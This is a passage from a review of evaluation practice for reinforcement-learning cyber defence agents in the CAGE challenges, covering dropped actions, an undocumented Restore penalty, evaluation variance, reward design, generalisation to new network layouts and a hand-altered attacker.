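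According to TTCP's documentation, a defender must wait for its current action to finish, but the documentation does not explain what happens if the defender acts sooner. The official CAGE Challenge tutorial, *Taking an Action*, lists "in progress" among the four possible results of an action. A defender that relies on the standard observation never receives this result, so it has to time its own actions.

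KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem through their checks for actions in progress. Rice and colleagues switched these checks off and ran both defenders for 100 episodes:

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the check | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Score without the check | −286.90 | −282.41 |
| Points lost | 99.58 | 145.98 |
| Additional Restores sent per episode | 103.45 | 145.98 |

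H-MARL Expert executed the same actions with and without the check at every step of all 100 episodes, so its entire 146-point loss came from penalties for Restores that never ran. KEEP's loss differs from its extra penalties by about 4 points, which could be due to chance. Without the checks, the two defenders would be only 4.49 points apart.

This may explain part of the 400-point gap between KEEP and the PPO team trained on the standard observation in ACDZero. If that team sent as many Restores to busy defenders as KEEP or H-MARL Expert did without a check, the penalties would account for roughly a quarter to a third of the gap. ACDZero does not report how many Restores the team sent.

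Dropped orders had also misled Rice and colleagues about supervision. Their supervisor was a program that knew where the attacker was and ordered Restores. Against a harsher attacker they had designed, it recovered 49% of the additional loss that this attacker caused KEEP, but only 14% for H-MARL Expert, so they concluded that a hierarchical defender was harder to direct. But only 60.5% of the supervisor's orders to KEEP had run, and 35.8% of its orders to H-MARL Expert, whose defenders were busy more of the time. When the supervisor waited until a defender was free, it recovered 67% of the additional loss for KEEP and 59% for H-MARL Expert, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

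A second conclusion, that decoys hurt a supervised defender, also lost most of its support. A hand-written defender with decoys had scored 244 points below one without them, but the gap fell to 41 points once orders went only to defenders that were free.

The same problem appears in a published trial of a language-model defender that had no option to wait. Rice and colleagues point to an analysis by the defender's developers of 499 decisions from one episode. In one group of 101 decisions, the common theme was ordering an Analyse action while a decoy was still being set up. The simulator drops any such order.

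### The Restore charge

The simulator deducts an undocumented one point for each Restore, even from a defender that always waits. A comment in the code describes the deduction as a flat penalty for the machine's downtime, although the published rules already penalise the work users lose while a machine is down.

KEEP sends 77.46 Restores per episode, so 77.46 of the 187.32 points it loses are Restore charges, or 41.4%. The same calculation for H-MARL Expert shows where most of the gap between them comes from:

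| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost per episode | 187.32 | 136.43 | 50.89 |
| Restore charges | 77.46 | 37.20 | 40.26 |
| All other losses | 109.86 | 99.23 | 10.63 |
| Charges as a share of the loss | 41.4% | 27.3% | |

Penalties for Restore actions account for 40.3 of the 50.89 points, or 79%. The remaining 10.6 points are too few to show that H-MARL Expert protects users' work better, because two runs of KEEP on the same 100 networks differed by up to 14.9 points.

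The calculation shows that H-MARL Expert scored higher mostly because it used Restore less often. Whether that makes it a better defender depends on whether one point is a fair penalty for rebuilding a machine. The calculation does not show what would happen without the penalty, because both developers trained their defenders with it, and a defender that didn't incur it would probably restore more often.

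### Chance in the evaluation

KEEP draws each action at random, using the probabilities that its neural network assigns. TTCP's evaluation script uses a fixed seed to make the simulated network's random draws repeatable, but it does not do this for the defender's choices, so the same command gives a different score each time. Rice and colleagues ran one two-episode evaluation twice and got −196.5 and −181.

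To measure the effect, they ran KEEP on the same 100 networks four times, with a different seed for its choices each time. Scores on the same network had a standard deviation of 59.39 points. The differences between networks had a standard deviation of only 21.03. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the share due to KEEP's own choices is

$$\frac{59.39^2}{59.39^2 + 21.03^2} = \frac{3527}{3969} \approx 88.9\%$$

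This share includes everything that follows from a different choice, such as the attacker taking another route. It is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 71.6% to 99.8%. Much of it comes from a few unusually variable episodes, and it falls to 72% without the five most variable.

The total standard deviation is $\sqrt{3969}$, or 63.0 points. Averaging over 100 episodes divides this by 10, which gives KEEP's score a standard error of 6.3 points.

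The contest's top two entries were only 4.65 points apart. If their scores varied as much as KEEP's, the standard error of the difference would be $6.3 \times \sqrt{2}$, or 8.9 points, nearly twice the difference itself. For a gap of 4.65 points to reach the usual 95% threshold, each entry would need

$$n = 2\left(\frac{1.96 \times 63.0}{4.65}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}410 \text{ episodes}$$

Even then, a true difference of that size would reach the threshold only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 2,900 episodes per entry. Testing both entries on the same networks would help little, because the networks account for little of the variation. If the top entries were as consistent as H-MARL Expert, whose standard deviation is about 50 points, the number of episodes needed to reach the threshold would drop to around 900.

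Evaluating an entry over 1,410 episodes could have taken up to 42 hours at the contest's time limit. CAGE 2 had used 1,000 episodes per condition and published confidence intervals.

### Greedy play and retraining

Researchers can also evaluate a policy greedily, by always taking its most probable action. KEEP scored −552.22 this way, against −187.32 with random draws, using the same trained weights and networks. One possible reason is that a greedy defender can repeat an unhelpful action for as long as its observation stays the same, while a random draw eventually breaks the loop. A new defender no better than KEEP, evaluated with random draws, would appear to beat a greedy KEEP baseline by about 365 points. Papers often do not state which method they used.

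Scores also depend on chance during training. KEEP's public training program generates 25 episodes in each round but learns from only five, all on a single network layout. It also leaves some random choices unseeded, so nobody can repeat a training run exactly. Rice and colleagues fixed the seeding, supplied a new layout each round and trained KEEP from scratch three times, for 2,000 rounds each. The resulting policies averaged −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97 over four evaluations. Only the last matched the released version, which averaged −191.34 in their tests.

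The 127-point range is nearly three times ACDZero's 44-point lead over KEEP. Some of it may reflect how quickly each run learned, since two of the three were still changing when training stopped. The runs also did not exactly repeat the original procedure, because of the repairs. Even so, comparing one trained policy from each method cannot show whether the higher score came from a better method or a luckier training run.

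Rice and colleagues also trained four pairs of KEEP policies with and without the check for actions in progress. The policies without the check were ahead in all four pairs after 100 rounds, but behind in all four from 200 rounds on. At 400 rounds, the averages were −458 with the check and −708 without it, even though all the policies had the check during this evaluation. The check changes several things in training at once, including which steps the policy learns from and which decision gets the credit for a later reward, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

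### Two measures of a needed recovery

ACDZero's developers reported that 61% of KEEP's recovery actions were needed, compared with 71% of their own defender's. That could mean that the attacker really was on the machine, or that the defender had good reason to suspect it. Rice and colleagues scored KEEP's Restores both ways:

| A Restore counts as correct if | KEEP's share correct |
|---|---|
| The attacker was on the machine just before the Restore finished | 45.6% |
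| The machine had raised an alert since its last Restore or Remove | 71.6% |

Judged by the true state of the network, KEEP chose more than twice as well as chance, since the attacker was present on a defended machine 18.9% of the time. The alert-based measure is more favourable to KEEP because alerts are poor evidence of the attacker's presence. In runs with a supervisor, 38% of defended machines had an outstanding alert at any given time, and the attacker was on only 28.5% of those.

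The ACDZero paper does not say which measure it used, and KEEP's 61% matches neither. Its comparison is therefore weak evidence that ACDZero chooses its targets better. The share is easy to miscalculate. Rice and colleagues first got less than 1% for KEEP because their record showed each machine after the Restore had already cleaned it.

A high share of correct Restores does not guarantee a good score either. When their all-knowing supervisor sent KEEP a Restore at every opportunity, 65.2% of the Restores that ran were correct, but the score fell by 333 points. The supervisor sent 401.8 orders per episode, and the simulator dropped all but about 74. When the supervisor waited for defenders to be free, it sent 74.3 orders, and exactly the same actions ran. The score rose by 327 points, one for each order it no longer sent, to about the same as KEEP's own.

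### Five published comparisons

Rice and colleagues next examined the contest leaderboard and four papers from 2026 that compare new defenders or attackers with KEEP or H-MARL. Two present the defenders ACDZero and HC-MARL. The other two test attackers. One is by Shaikh and colleagues, and the other introduces Trident, a framework that uses language models to find weaknesses in learned defenders. Rice and colleagues checked each comparison for four details: the exact version of the defender, how its score was sampled and how much it varied, what was measured in which scenario, and which attacker the defender faced. No comparison provided all four.

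| Comparison | Main omissions and differences |
|---|---|
| Contest leaderboard | One average per entry, with no seeds or measure of variation; no public code or weights for the top four |
| Trident | A retrained KEEP, with no way to identify the exact weights behind its score |
| ACDZero | No definition of a needed recovery and no count of Restores |
| HC-MARL | Code available only on request; a scenario with seven defenders instead of five |
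| Shaikh and colleagues | No seeds or measure of variation; no identification of the H-MARL weights |

Some published numbers are also hard to reconcile. The ACDZero paper reports a standard deviation of 21 for KEEP's scores, but Rice and colleagues measured standard deviations between 49 and 83 in four runs. The HC-MARL paper lists about 230 Restores per episode, for which TTCP's penalty would deduct about 230 points, yet it reports a score of −146.2. Either its scores leave out the penalty, or the scored runs used far fewer Restores. Rice and colleagues had not asked either team for an explanation.

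In HC-MARL's own tests, removing the hand-written security rules lowered the score of the same team of learned commanders and defenders by 242 points to −388.5, far below KEEP's score. The rules, rather than the chain of command, are therefore the likely source of HC-MARL's lead over other defenders.

Rice and colleagues propose that every published CAGE 4 score should come with five disclosures:

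- the exact weights and code, and whether the defender is the released version or a retrained one
- whether it sampled its actions or played greedily, with the seeds, the number of episodes and what the reported spread measures
- the scenario and scoring rule, including the definition of a correct recovery
- the attacker
- whether action counts refer to orders sent or actions carried out, with both figures for Restores

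Most of this would fit in a paragraph, but the number of orders sent is harder to report because TTCP's evaluation script records only the actions that ran.

### The maintainers' response

Parts of the problem had been public since the contest. In April 2024, a user asked how to interpret an action's reported success when another action was starting. The challenge lead replied that the simulator ignores further actions from a defender that is still carrying one out, and the maintainers closed the question because this was the intended behaviour.

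Another user reported that the simulator did not consistently count the penalty for Restore actions by defenders it controls itself. The maintainers replied that they would update the documentation but probably not the code, because changing the code would make it impossible to compare agents after the challenge. They closed the report on 1 May 2024, nine days before the contest ended. The October 2025 version that Rice and colleagues audited still had no Restore penalty in its reward tables.

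Keeping scores comparable is a good reason not to alter a contest while it is running, but a weaker reason to reject the repairs that Rice and colleagues suggest. Documenting the penalty would not change any score. Applying it only to orders that the simulator accepts would not affect KEEP or H-MARL Expert, since both already wait. It would raise the scores of defenders that don't wait, so their old and new results would no longer be comparable. For CAGE 2, the Turing Institute made a separate repaired version, which leaves the original available for comparison.

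The maintainers had not seen a report of the charge for dropped Restores when they replied. Rice and colleagues searched the public issue lists in October 2026 and found no mention of it. They did find an unanswered report that the evaluation script adds up the rewards returned by the entrant's own wrapper, so a wrapper could change the entrant's score. They give no example of an entrant doing this.

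### Pitfalls across the wider field

In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) looked for similar weaknesses in research that applies deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to security. Their searches in April and December 2025 found 1,603 distinct papers. They kept the 363 that appeared in highly ranked venues, or that came from reputable publishers and had more than ten citations a year. Screening for topic, language and length left 66 papers, published between 2018 and 2025.

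The reviewers drew up a list of 11 pitfalls from a pilot review of 37 of the papers. Two people then judged each paper independently, marking every pitfall as present, partly present or absent. They agreed on 81.5% of the judgements and settled the rest by discussion, choosing the more lenient verdict when the evidence was unclear.

| Pitfall | Papers where present | Papers where partly present | Combined share |
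|---|---|---|---|
| No clear evidence that training had levelled off | 28 | 19 | 71% |
| Missing training settings | 21 | 24 | 68% |
| Too little analysis of variation between training runs | 38 | 6 | 67% |
| No allowance for information hidden from the agent | 20 | 20 | 61% |
| Incomplete description of the learning task | 4 | 35 | 59% |
| No allowance for changing conditions or opponents | 23 | 13 | 55% |
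| Unclear source of the improvement | 15 | 18 | 50% |
| Weak case for using reinforcement learning | 8 | 21 | 44% |
| Oversimplified environment | 12 | 15 | 41% |
| Incorrect model of the security task | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| Unrealistic assumptions about deployment | 10 | 9 | 29% |

Every paper had at least two pitfalls. The average was 5.8 per paper counting partial cases, or about three counting only pitfalls that were fully present.

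These figures describe the wider field better than they describe cyber defence gyms. Only seven of the 66 papers concern autonomous cyber defence, and the reviewers excluded multi-agent systems, the subject of CAGE 3 and 4. They also chose not to publish their verdicts on individual papers, so others cannot check them.

McFadden and colleagues used MiniCAGE to demonstrate some of the pitfalls. They trained PPO defenders 20 times with each of four combinations of settings. Changing a single setting made a large difference to the score after 2.5 million steps. By then, scores had levelled off for two combinations but were still improving for the other two, so a comparison would have been premature.

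Another experiment tested how much it matters which side moves first:

| Trained with | Score when the attacker moves first | Score when the defender moves first | Score with a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Random order | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

Defenders that moved first in training lost more than four times as many points when the attacker moved first instead. Defenders trained with the attacker moving first were affected much less when the order was switched. A policy that depends on moving first relies on a feature of the simulator that will not hold on a real network.

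### Which comparisons hold up

Reruns by Rice and colleagues support the published scores of KEEP and H-MARL Expert, which both lie within the 95% intervals from those reruns (−203 to −180 and −141 to −122, respectively). Their advantage over a team that does nothing is about 6,400 points, far more than chance, retraining or the Restore penalty could explain.

The 51-point gap between the two defenders is also too large to be chance in the evaluation, at more than six times its standard error, although it mostly reflects how often they restore machines. KEEP's 80-point deficit to the contest winner is too large to be chance in the evaluation as well. But it is smaller than the range between retrained versions of KEEP, so it is better evidence about the released policy than about what KEEP's method can achieve. The same is true of ACDZero's lead over KEEP. Training each method several times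 would settle whether the methods themselves differ, but it would take much more computing time.

CAGE 2 ran 1,000 evaluation episodes per condition, so chance is a smaller concern. Its ranking fairly records how the entries performed on the original code, but nobody has published a ranking of the same entries on the repaired version.

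## Experiments that change the reward or the network

The contests compared defenders that differed in many ways, so a better score rarely had a single explanation. Several research groups have instead kept a scripted attacker and changed only either the reward the defender learns from or the network it protects.

### Sparse and dense rewards

Most cyber gyms use dense rewards, which combine penalties for many states and actions and change at almost every step. A sparse reward depends on only one or two conditions, such as whether the whole network is clean. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute began with dense rewards in 2023, when they tried normalising the CAGE reward, scaling it linearly, scaling it non-linearly and adding a curiosity bonus. The results were inconclusive, and the researchers judged the defenders only by their episode rewards. In *Structural Generalization in Autonomous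 Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Nyberg and Johnson (2024) objected that the study built on CardiffUni's defender, whose hand-written rules make the results hard to interpret.

The same researchers later ran a much larger experiment. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, compared five rewards:

| Reward | Yawning Titan, per step | MiniCAGE, per step |
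|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the employees' subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Combined sparse | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Simple dense | −1 for each compromised machine | Not tested |
| Complex dense | The same, plus penalties for restoring, placing decoys and doing nothing | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

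The Yawning Titan networks had 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 machines connected in a line. The attacker launched an attack in 90% of steps, and every attack succeeded. The defender could scan the network or restore a machine, and in an extended version could also place decoys. In MiniCAGE the attacker was B-line. Bates and colleagues trained 25 defenders with PPO for each combination of settings and tested them over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. They then repeated the main comparisons with DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm that learns the value of each action rather than a policy directly.

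### Counting compromised machines

Episode rewards on different scales cannot be compared, so Bates and colleagues needed a measure of security that did not depend on the reward. They counted the machines under the attacker's control, both during each step and at its end, and took the larger number:

$$C_t = \max\left(m_t^{\text{intra}},\ m_t^{\text{end}}\right)$$

Lower counts are better. If the attacker takes a third machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the count for that step is three, even though only two machines are compromised when the step ends.

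Such intrusions can leave the reward unchanged. When the attacker moved first, defenders trained with the sparse positive reward earned the maximum of 100 points per episode, although the attacker took a machine in about 90 of the 100 steps. That average of 0.9 machines per step was the lowest possible under those rules.

The table gives the PPO results in Yawning Titan with decoys, averaged over all network sizes and turn orders.

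| Reward | Average machines compromised | 95% interval | Average in the worst 5% of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined sparse | 2.00 | 1.38 to 2.63 | 2.16 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.02 to 3.36 | 2.87 |
| Complex dense | 6.21 | 5.10 to 7.32 | 6.52 |
| Simple dense | 6.29 | 5.14 to 7.44 | 6.60 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 9.10 to 11.47 | 10.90 |

DQN produced a similar pattern, with averages of 1.12 and 1.48 for the two best sparse rewards and 3.80 and 5.44 for the dense ones. The sparse negative reward did badly with both algorithms because a defender that improves at all soon stops losing every machine and then has nothing left to learn from. The sparse positive reward avoids this because every episode starts with a clean network, so even an untrained defender earns some reward and can learn to keep earning it for longer.

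Sparse rewards also made training more reliable in some respects. On the 50-machine network, with decoys and the attacker moving first, all 25 training runs with each of the two best sparse rewards reached the optimum, while none of the runs with a dense reward did. The difference was less clear in a standardised measure of variation between runs, which was 0.12 for both sparse positive and simple dense rewards, 0.19 for combined sparse and 0.31 for complex dense. Fluctuation within a training run was more than 20 times as large with dense rewards. Some of that difference may come from the larger scale of dense rewards, which reach about −1,000 per episode, because the paper describes a correction for scale only for the variation between runs.

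Bates and colleagues also checked whether positive numbers, rather than sparsity, explained the advantage. They subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, so that a clean step earned 0 and any other step −1, and the results on ten machines were similar. Making the simple dense reward positive did not bring its results close to those of the sparse rewards. In a follow-up, however, adding a constant to the reward affected training until they modified PPO so that its policy and value networks no longer shared a limit on update size. The sign of a reward can therefore affect training in standard software even though it does not change which policy is best.

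In one test with 50 machines, no decoys and the defender moving first, the dense rewards did better than the sparse positive reward, with averages of 8.3 and 8.8 compromised machines against 12.7. The paper gives 14.3 for the combined sparse reward in the same test, but its averages imply 1.4, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The paper also reports an average of 8.73 compromised machines in a network of five, which is impossible. The overall averages in the table above are consistent with a value of about 1.7.

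### Fewer intrusions but more disruptions in MiniCAGE

The advantage of sparse rewards was much smaller in MiniCAGE, and came with a serious drawback:

| Reward | Average machines compromised | Average in the worst 5% of tests | Server disruptions per episode | Restores per episode | Restores of employees' computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 | 66.3 | 62.9 |
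| Combined sparse | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 | 75.2 | 62.9 |
| Standard CAGE 2 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 | 85.6 | 16.3 |
| Sparse negative | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 | 28.6 | 6.7 |

Defenders trained with the sparse positive reward had 9% fewer compromised machines on average than those trained with the standard reward, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. In the worst 5% of tests, they had 54% more compromised machines. They also let the attacker disrupt the operational server about nine times as often. The sparse positive reward is zero whether the attacker holds one employee's computer or has disrupted the server, so it gives the defender no reason to protect the server first once the network is no longer clean.

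Bates and colleagues consider these policies better aligned with security because they kept more than 90% of root-level intrusions on employees' computers, which have the fewest privileges. Defenders trained with the standard reward let the attacker into the enterprise servers far more often but almost always protected the operational server. The better choice depends on how much the organisation relies on that server, so a count that weights all machines equally is not enough to decide between them.

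Bates and colleagues also report that defenders trained with sparse rewards used Restore less often, even without a penalty for using it. That was true in MiniCAGE but not in Yawning Titan when the attacker moved first. In that setting, defenders trained with the sparse positive reward restored a machine in all 100 steps, compared with 88 for the simple dense reward and 81 for the complex dense reward.

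The MiniCAGE defenders trained on the standard reward also performed poorly. They lost about 99 points per episode, 85.6 of them on Restores. CardiffUni's contest winner lost only 13.8 points over the same number of steps against the same attacker, although on the original code. Bates and colleagues used default training settings, and their standard-reward defenders were evidently far from the best policy for that reward. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which rewards are easy to learn from than of how a well-trained defender behaves.

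### When leaving an intruder scores better

In CAGE 2, the defender loses as many points for one Restore as for ten steps of attacker root access on an employee's computer. The table compares two defenders over 40 steps when an attacker has root access on one such computer and other defences stop it from going further. The attacker regains root access three steps after each Restore.

| Defender | Steps ending with the attacker in control | Restores | CAGE 2 score | Sparse positive score |
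|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the attacker in place | 40 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Restores after every takeover | 10 | 10 | −11 | 30 |

Under the CAGE 2 penalties, the defender that does nothing scores 7 points better than the one that restores hosts. Restoring scores better only if leaving the attacker in place would add more than 0.7 disruptions of the operational server per episode, at 10 points each. Under the sparse positive reward, the defender that restores hosts scores higher.

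The MiniCAGE defenders partly fit this pattern. Those trained with the standard reward restored employees' computers 16 times per episode and enterprise servers 57 times, while those trained with the sparse positive reward restored employees' computers 63 times and enterprise servers 3 times. Bates and colleagues question other equivalences in the penalties. The defender receives the same penalty when an attacker has root access on an enterprise server as when the attacker has root access on the operational server and is only one action away from a disruption.

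In their guide, Hicks and colleagues recommend sparse rewards when an episode begins with an uncompromised network, but warn that a defender may receive too few rewards to learn from. The guide's first two authors also wrote the reward study, so the recommendation does not independently support the study's results.

### Who moves first

McFadden and colleagues switched the turn order after training and found that some defenders then performed badly. Bates and colleagues instead used the same turn order to train and test each defender. In their third arrangement, the order alternated from step to step, so the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row. They call this "random" because chance decides which order comes first in an episode. The figures are the average numbers of compromised machines in Yawning Titan, with PPO and decoys.

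| Turn order | Sparse positive | Combined sparse | Simple dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.13 |
| Defender first | 0.27 | 0.61 | 2.98 |
| Alternating | 6.91 | 4.50 | 11.75 |

The order of moves changed the defenders' tactics as well as their results. With the sparse positive reward and the attacker moving first, the defenders used only Restore. When the defenders moved first, they placed decoys in more than 99% of steps. The network and the attacker's script were the same in both cases, so a claim that decoys work better than Restore, or the reverse, could depend entirely on which side moves first.

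Part of the decline under the alternating order occurred because PPO had difficulty learning the task. Under that order, DQN defenders averaged 1.42 and 1.23 compromised machines with the two best sparse rewards, but 9.30 with the simple dense reward. On the 50-machine network, the best of the 25 PPO runs with each of these sparse rewards averaged 0.94, but the typical run was far worse. Bates and colleagues recommend the alternating order as the default for evaluation.

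### Why a fixed-length observation ties a policy to one network

A conventional policy for CAGE 2 learns separately about each position in its 52-bit input. If bits 9 to 12 describe a particular server during training but later describe an employee's computer, the policy will respond to alerts on that computer as if the server were under attack. A fourteenth machine would also need 11 new actions, for which the trained network has no weights.

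Position also conveys information that the bits leave out. Each decoy works only on certain operating systems, and the 52 bits do not include which one each machine runs. A defender can learn by trial and error which decoys work on the third machine, but what it learns becomes wrong if the third machine changes.

Attention models avoid the problem in the same way as KEEP's graph network, by applying the same weights to every machine. Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, treat each machine as an "entity" with its own short list of features. One encoder processes every machine's list, and a transformer then combines information across machines. To choose a target, the policy computes a query $q$ for the defender and a key $k_i$ for each machine. It picks machine $i$ with probability

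$$p_i = \frac{\exp\left(q^\top k_i / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(q^\top k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and of each key. Suppose the exponent is 2 for a compromised machine and 0 for a clean one. The policy picks the compromised machine 88% of the time. A second clean machine adds another term to the sum but needs no new weights, and the probability falls to 79%. With 50 clean machines it would be only 13%. A policy of this kind can therefore run on a network of any size, but if it draws its actions at random, it may become too indecisive on a network much larger than those it trained on.

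### Altered versions of CAGE 2

In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), the Apple team that came second in CAGE 2, tested how well their own entries coped with changes to the network. They ran six trained defenders, without retraining, on three altered scenarios. The first swapped the names and operating systems of four employees' computers and changed the routes leading from them. The second swapped the names and operating systems of two enterprise servers. The third left the machines unchanged but let each of the four employees' computers lead to both enterprise servers instead of one. The table adds up the average scores from six conditions, as the contest did.

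| Defender | Original | Computers swapped | Servers swapped | Extra routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ensembles | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| Ensemble | −58.6 | −147.2 | −183.6 | −74.1 |
| PPO trained on a sequence of settings | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| The same, with a learned representation of actions | −72.3 | −166.2 | −172.5 | −103.5 |
| Tuned PPO | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
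| Hierarchical PPO | −120.2 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 |

The swaps roughly tripled the losses of the contest's runner-up, the ensemble of ensembles, which then scored worse than defenders it had beaten on the original network. A simple rule that only used Restore stayed within a few percent of its original score in all three scenarios, but that score was −824, so the learned defenders still scored far better.

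Extra routes increased losses much less, by at most 43%. Wolk and colleagues consider this the most realistic of the three changes, because an organisation usually knows what its machines are but may not know every path between them. The swaps are closer to an error in the organisation's inventory.

Swapping the servers raised the runner-up's loss against Meander over 100 steps from 19.5 to 45.1, although the attack routes stayed the same. Wolk and colleagues attribute the increase to decoys that no longer suited the machines' operating systems, but they did not test this explanation separately. The swap also put each server's alerts in the wrong position for the policy, which may also have contributed.

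### Entity-based policies in Yawning Titan

Symes Thompson and colleagues trained conventional and entity-based policies to defend random Yawning Titan networks of 10, 20 or 40 machines. The network either stayed the same throughout training or changed every episode. The conventional policy learned well on a fixed network but struggled on changing ones, while the entity-based policy did well in both cases. The comparison on fixed networks is less informative because training for the two policies used different versions of PPO and different learning rates.

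They then tested three entity-based policies on 1,000 new networks of every size. Each policy had been trained on changing networks of one size. The score is the percentage of clean machines, averaged over the episode.

| Trained on | Tested on 10 machines | Tested on 20 | Tested on 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 machines | 93.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |
| 20 machines | 93.8 | 96.2 | 95.5 |
| 40 machines | 92.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |

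Symes Thompson and colleagues describe most of the differences as negligible. The one exception is larger than it looks in percentages. On 40 machines, a score of 97.6 means that about one machine was compromised at a time, and a score of 95.5 means that 1.8 were, so the policy trained on 20 machines let the attacker hold nearly twice as many machines as the others did. The policy trained on 40 machines also had at least one very bad result, a score of 16.1 on a 10-machine network.

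These policies observed each machine's vulnerability and a reliable flag for whether the attacker had compromised it, but not the connections between machines. Their success on new layouts shows that a defender can do well in this game without knowing the layout, by restoring whichever machine is flagged, so it isn't evidence that the policies can reason about an unfamiliar layout.

### KEEP's design on unseen layouts

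The experiments in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* give the policy the connections between machines. Each KEEP policy was trained on a single random Yawning Titan network and tested on 50 others of the same size. A score of 1 means the attacker never compromised a machine.

| Policy | 10 machines | 20 machines | 40 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
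| Conventional, standard observation | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Graph network tied to machine order | 0.42 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Flexible graph network | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Flexible graph network with a summary of the whole network | 0.82 | 0.56 | >0.99 |

Reading a graph is not enough to free a policy from a fixed order of machines. The policy in the second row used a graph network to describe each machine but then joined the descriptions into a fixed-length list, which tied it to one order again. The version with a summary did best at every size, although its dip at 20 machines suggests that results depend partly on the single network used for training. When the developers tested the 40-machine policies on networks of other sizes, the version with a summary stayed nearly perfect up to 50 machines and then declined faster than the one without.

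The same team also tested the design on CAGE 2. On the original network, the flexible version with a summary scored −60.1, slightly below the version tied to machine order (−57.3) and CardiffUni (−54.6). After a complete reshuffle of the machines, the flexible versions' scores changed by less than 2%, while the order-bound version fell to −1,951, about the same as choosing actions at random. The flexible versions' stability follows from their design, since their calculations do not depend on machine order. All three versions had the same observations, so the comparison isolates the effect of tying a policy to that order.

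Changing the number of machines is a harder test. Adding or removing one machine usually made little difference, although the version without a summary did worse after an enterprise server was removed. It rarely defended the employees' subnet, apparently because it had no view of the whole network. Both flexible versions had difficulty when eight employee computers were added, and the one with a summary had more.

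These tests concern KEEP's design, not the weights released for CAGE 4, where KEEP scored −194 on networks whose layout changed every episode. Rice and colleagues compared KEEP's original training on a single layout with training that supplied new layouts. The single-layout version led at every checkpoint before the last but finished 70.4 points behind. This is only weak evidence that varied layouts help, because the comparison used one random seed and other retraining runs differed by more than 70.4 points.

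### One general policy or several specialists

Nyberg and Johnson compared graph-based defenders, which can run on networks of different sizes, with conventional defenders trained separately for each network. They trained the graph-based defenders on a version of CAGE 2 with 13 hosts and tested them on seven versions with 10 to 16 hosts. The best graph-based defender averaged a total score of −113 and the conventional defenders −78, so the graph-based defender lost about 45% more points. Untrained conventional defenders scored −2,104. The standard deviations, 63 and 42, are large, but the ranking is consistent with the small loss that KEEP's developers found on the original network.

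Retraining was also quick. Each specialist took about four minutes to train, so all seven together took less time than the one general, graph-based defender, which took about 40 minutes. With specialists, someone still has to notice that the network has changed and update the simulator, which matters more when machines join and leave the network every day.

### New services, sensors and goals

Most of the evidence for flexible policies concerns the order, number and connections of machines, and new services are a separate problem. Nyberg and Johnson removed decoys from the defender's actions because the defender's observations did not show which decoys a machine could run. This avoided the problem that Wolk and colleagues thought had made their defenders fail when the servers were swapped. KEEP's observations for CAGE 2 include each machine's operating system and patches, so that information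 stays with a machine when it moves. But KEEP encodes each known operating system as a separate input, so one absent from training would have no trained weights. Entity-based policies similarly need a new encoder for a type of machine with different features.

None of these experiments replaced the sensors after training. The defenders in Yawning Titan could always tell which machines were compromised, and the altered CAGE 2 networks produced the same kinds of alert as the original. A defender that copes with ten more machines might still fail if a new monitoring product reported intrusions later or raised more false alarms.

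In the reward experiments, Bates and colleagues trained a new set of defenders for each reward and did not test whether a trained defender could adapt when an organisation's priorities changed. CAGE 4 comes closest to such a test, because its penalties change with the mission phase and KEEP receives the current phase as an input. But KEEP was trained on all three phases, so its score does not show how it would handle a new one.

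## Experiments that replace the scripted attacker

KEEP and H-MARL Expert earned their published CAGE 4 scores against the official scripted attacker, which they had trained against. The organisers also tested the leading entries against stealthier and more aggressive variants, but the ACDZero and HC-MARL papers ranked their defenders only against the official version. Other researchers have since tested trained defenders, unchanged, against different attackers.

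### An attacker altered by hand

Rice and colleagues made the simplest change. Their attacker, Wrecker, has the same actions as the official script and does not learn. They rewrote six of the script's eight rows of probabilities by hand and made the attacker favour machines it already controls. The table gives the main changes.

| Situation | Attacker's choice | Official script | Wrecker |
|---|---|---|---|
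| Has scanned a machine, subnet not yet searched | Exploit it | 50% | 80% |
| Has user access, subnet not yet searched | Gain root access | 50% | 90% |
| Has root access, subnet not yet searched | Disrupt the machine or degrade its services | 50% | 95% |
| Picking the next machine | One where it already has root access | No preference | 64% of the weight |

Against Wrecker, on the same 100 networks, KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843. Each lost about six times as many points as before. The standard error of KEEP's score against Wrecker is about 32 points, so chance cannot explain KEEP's drop.

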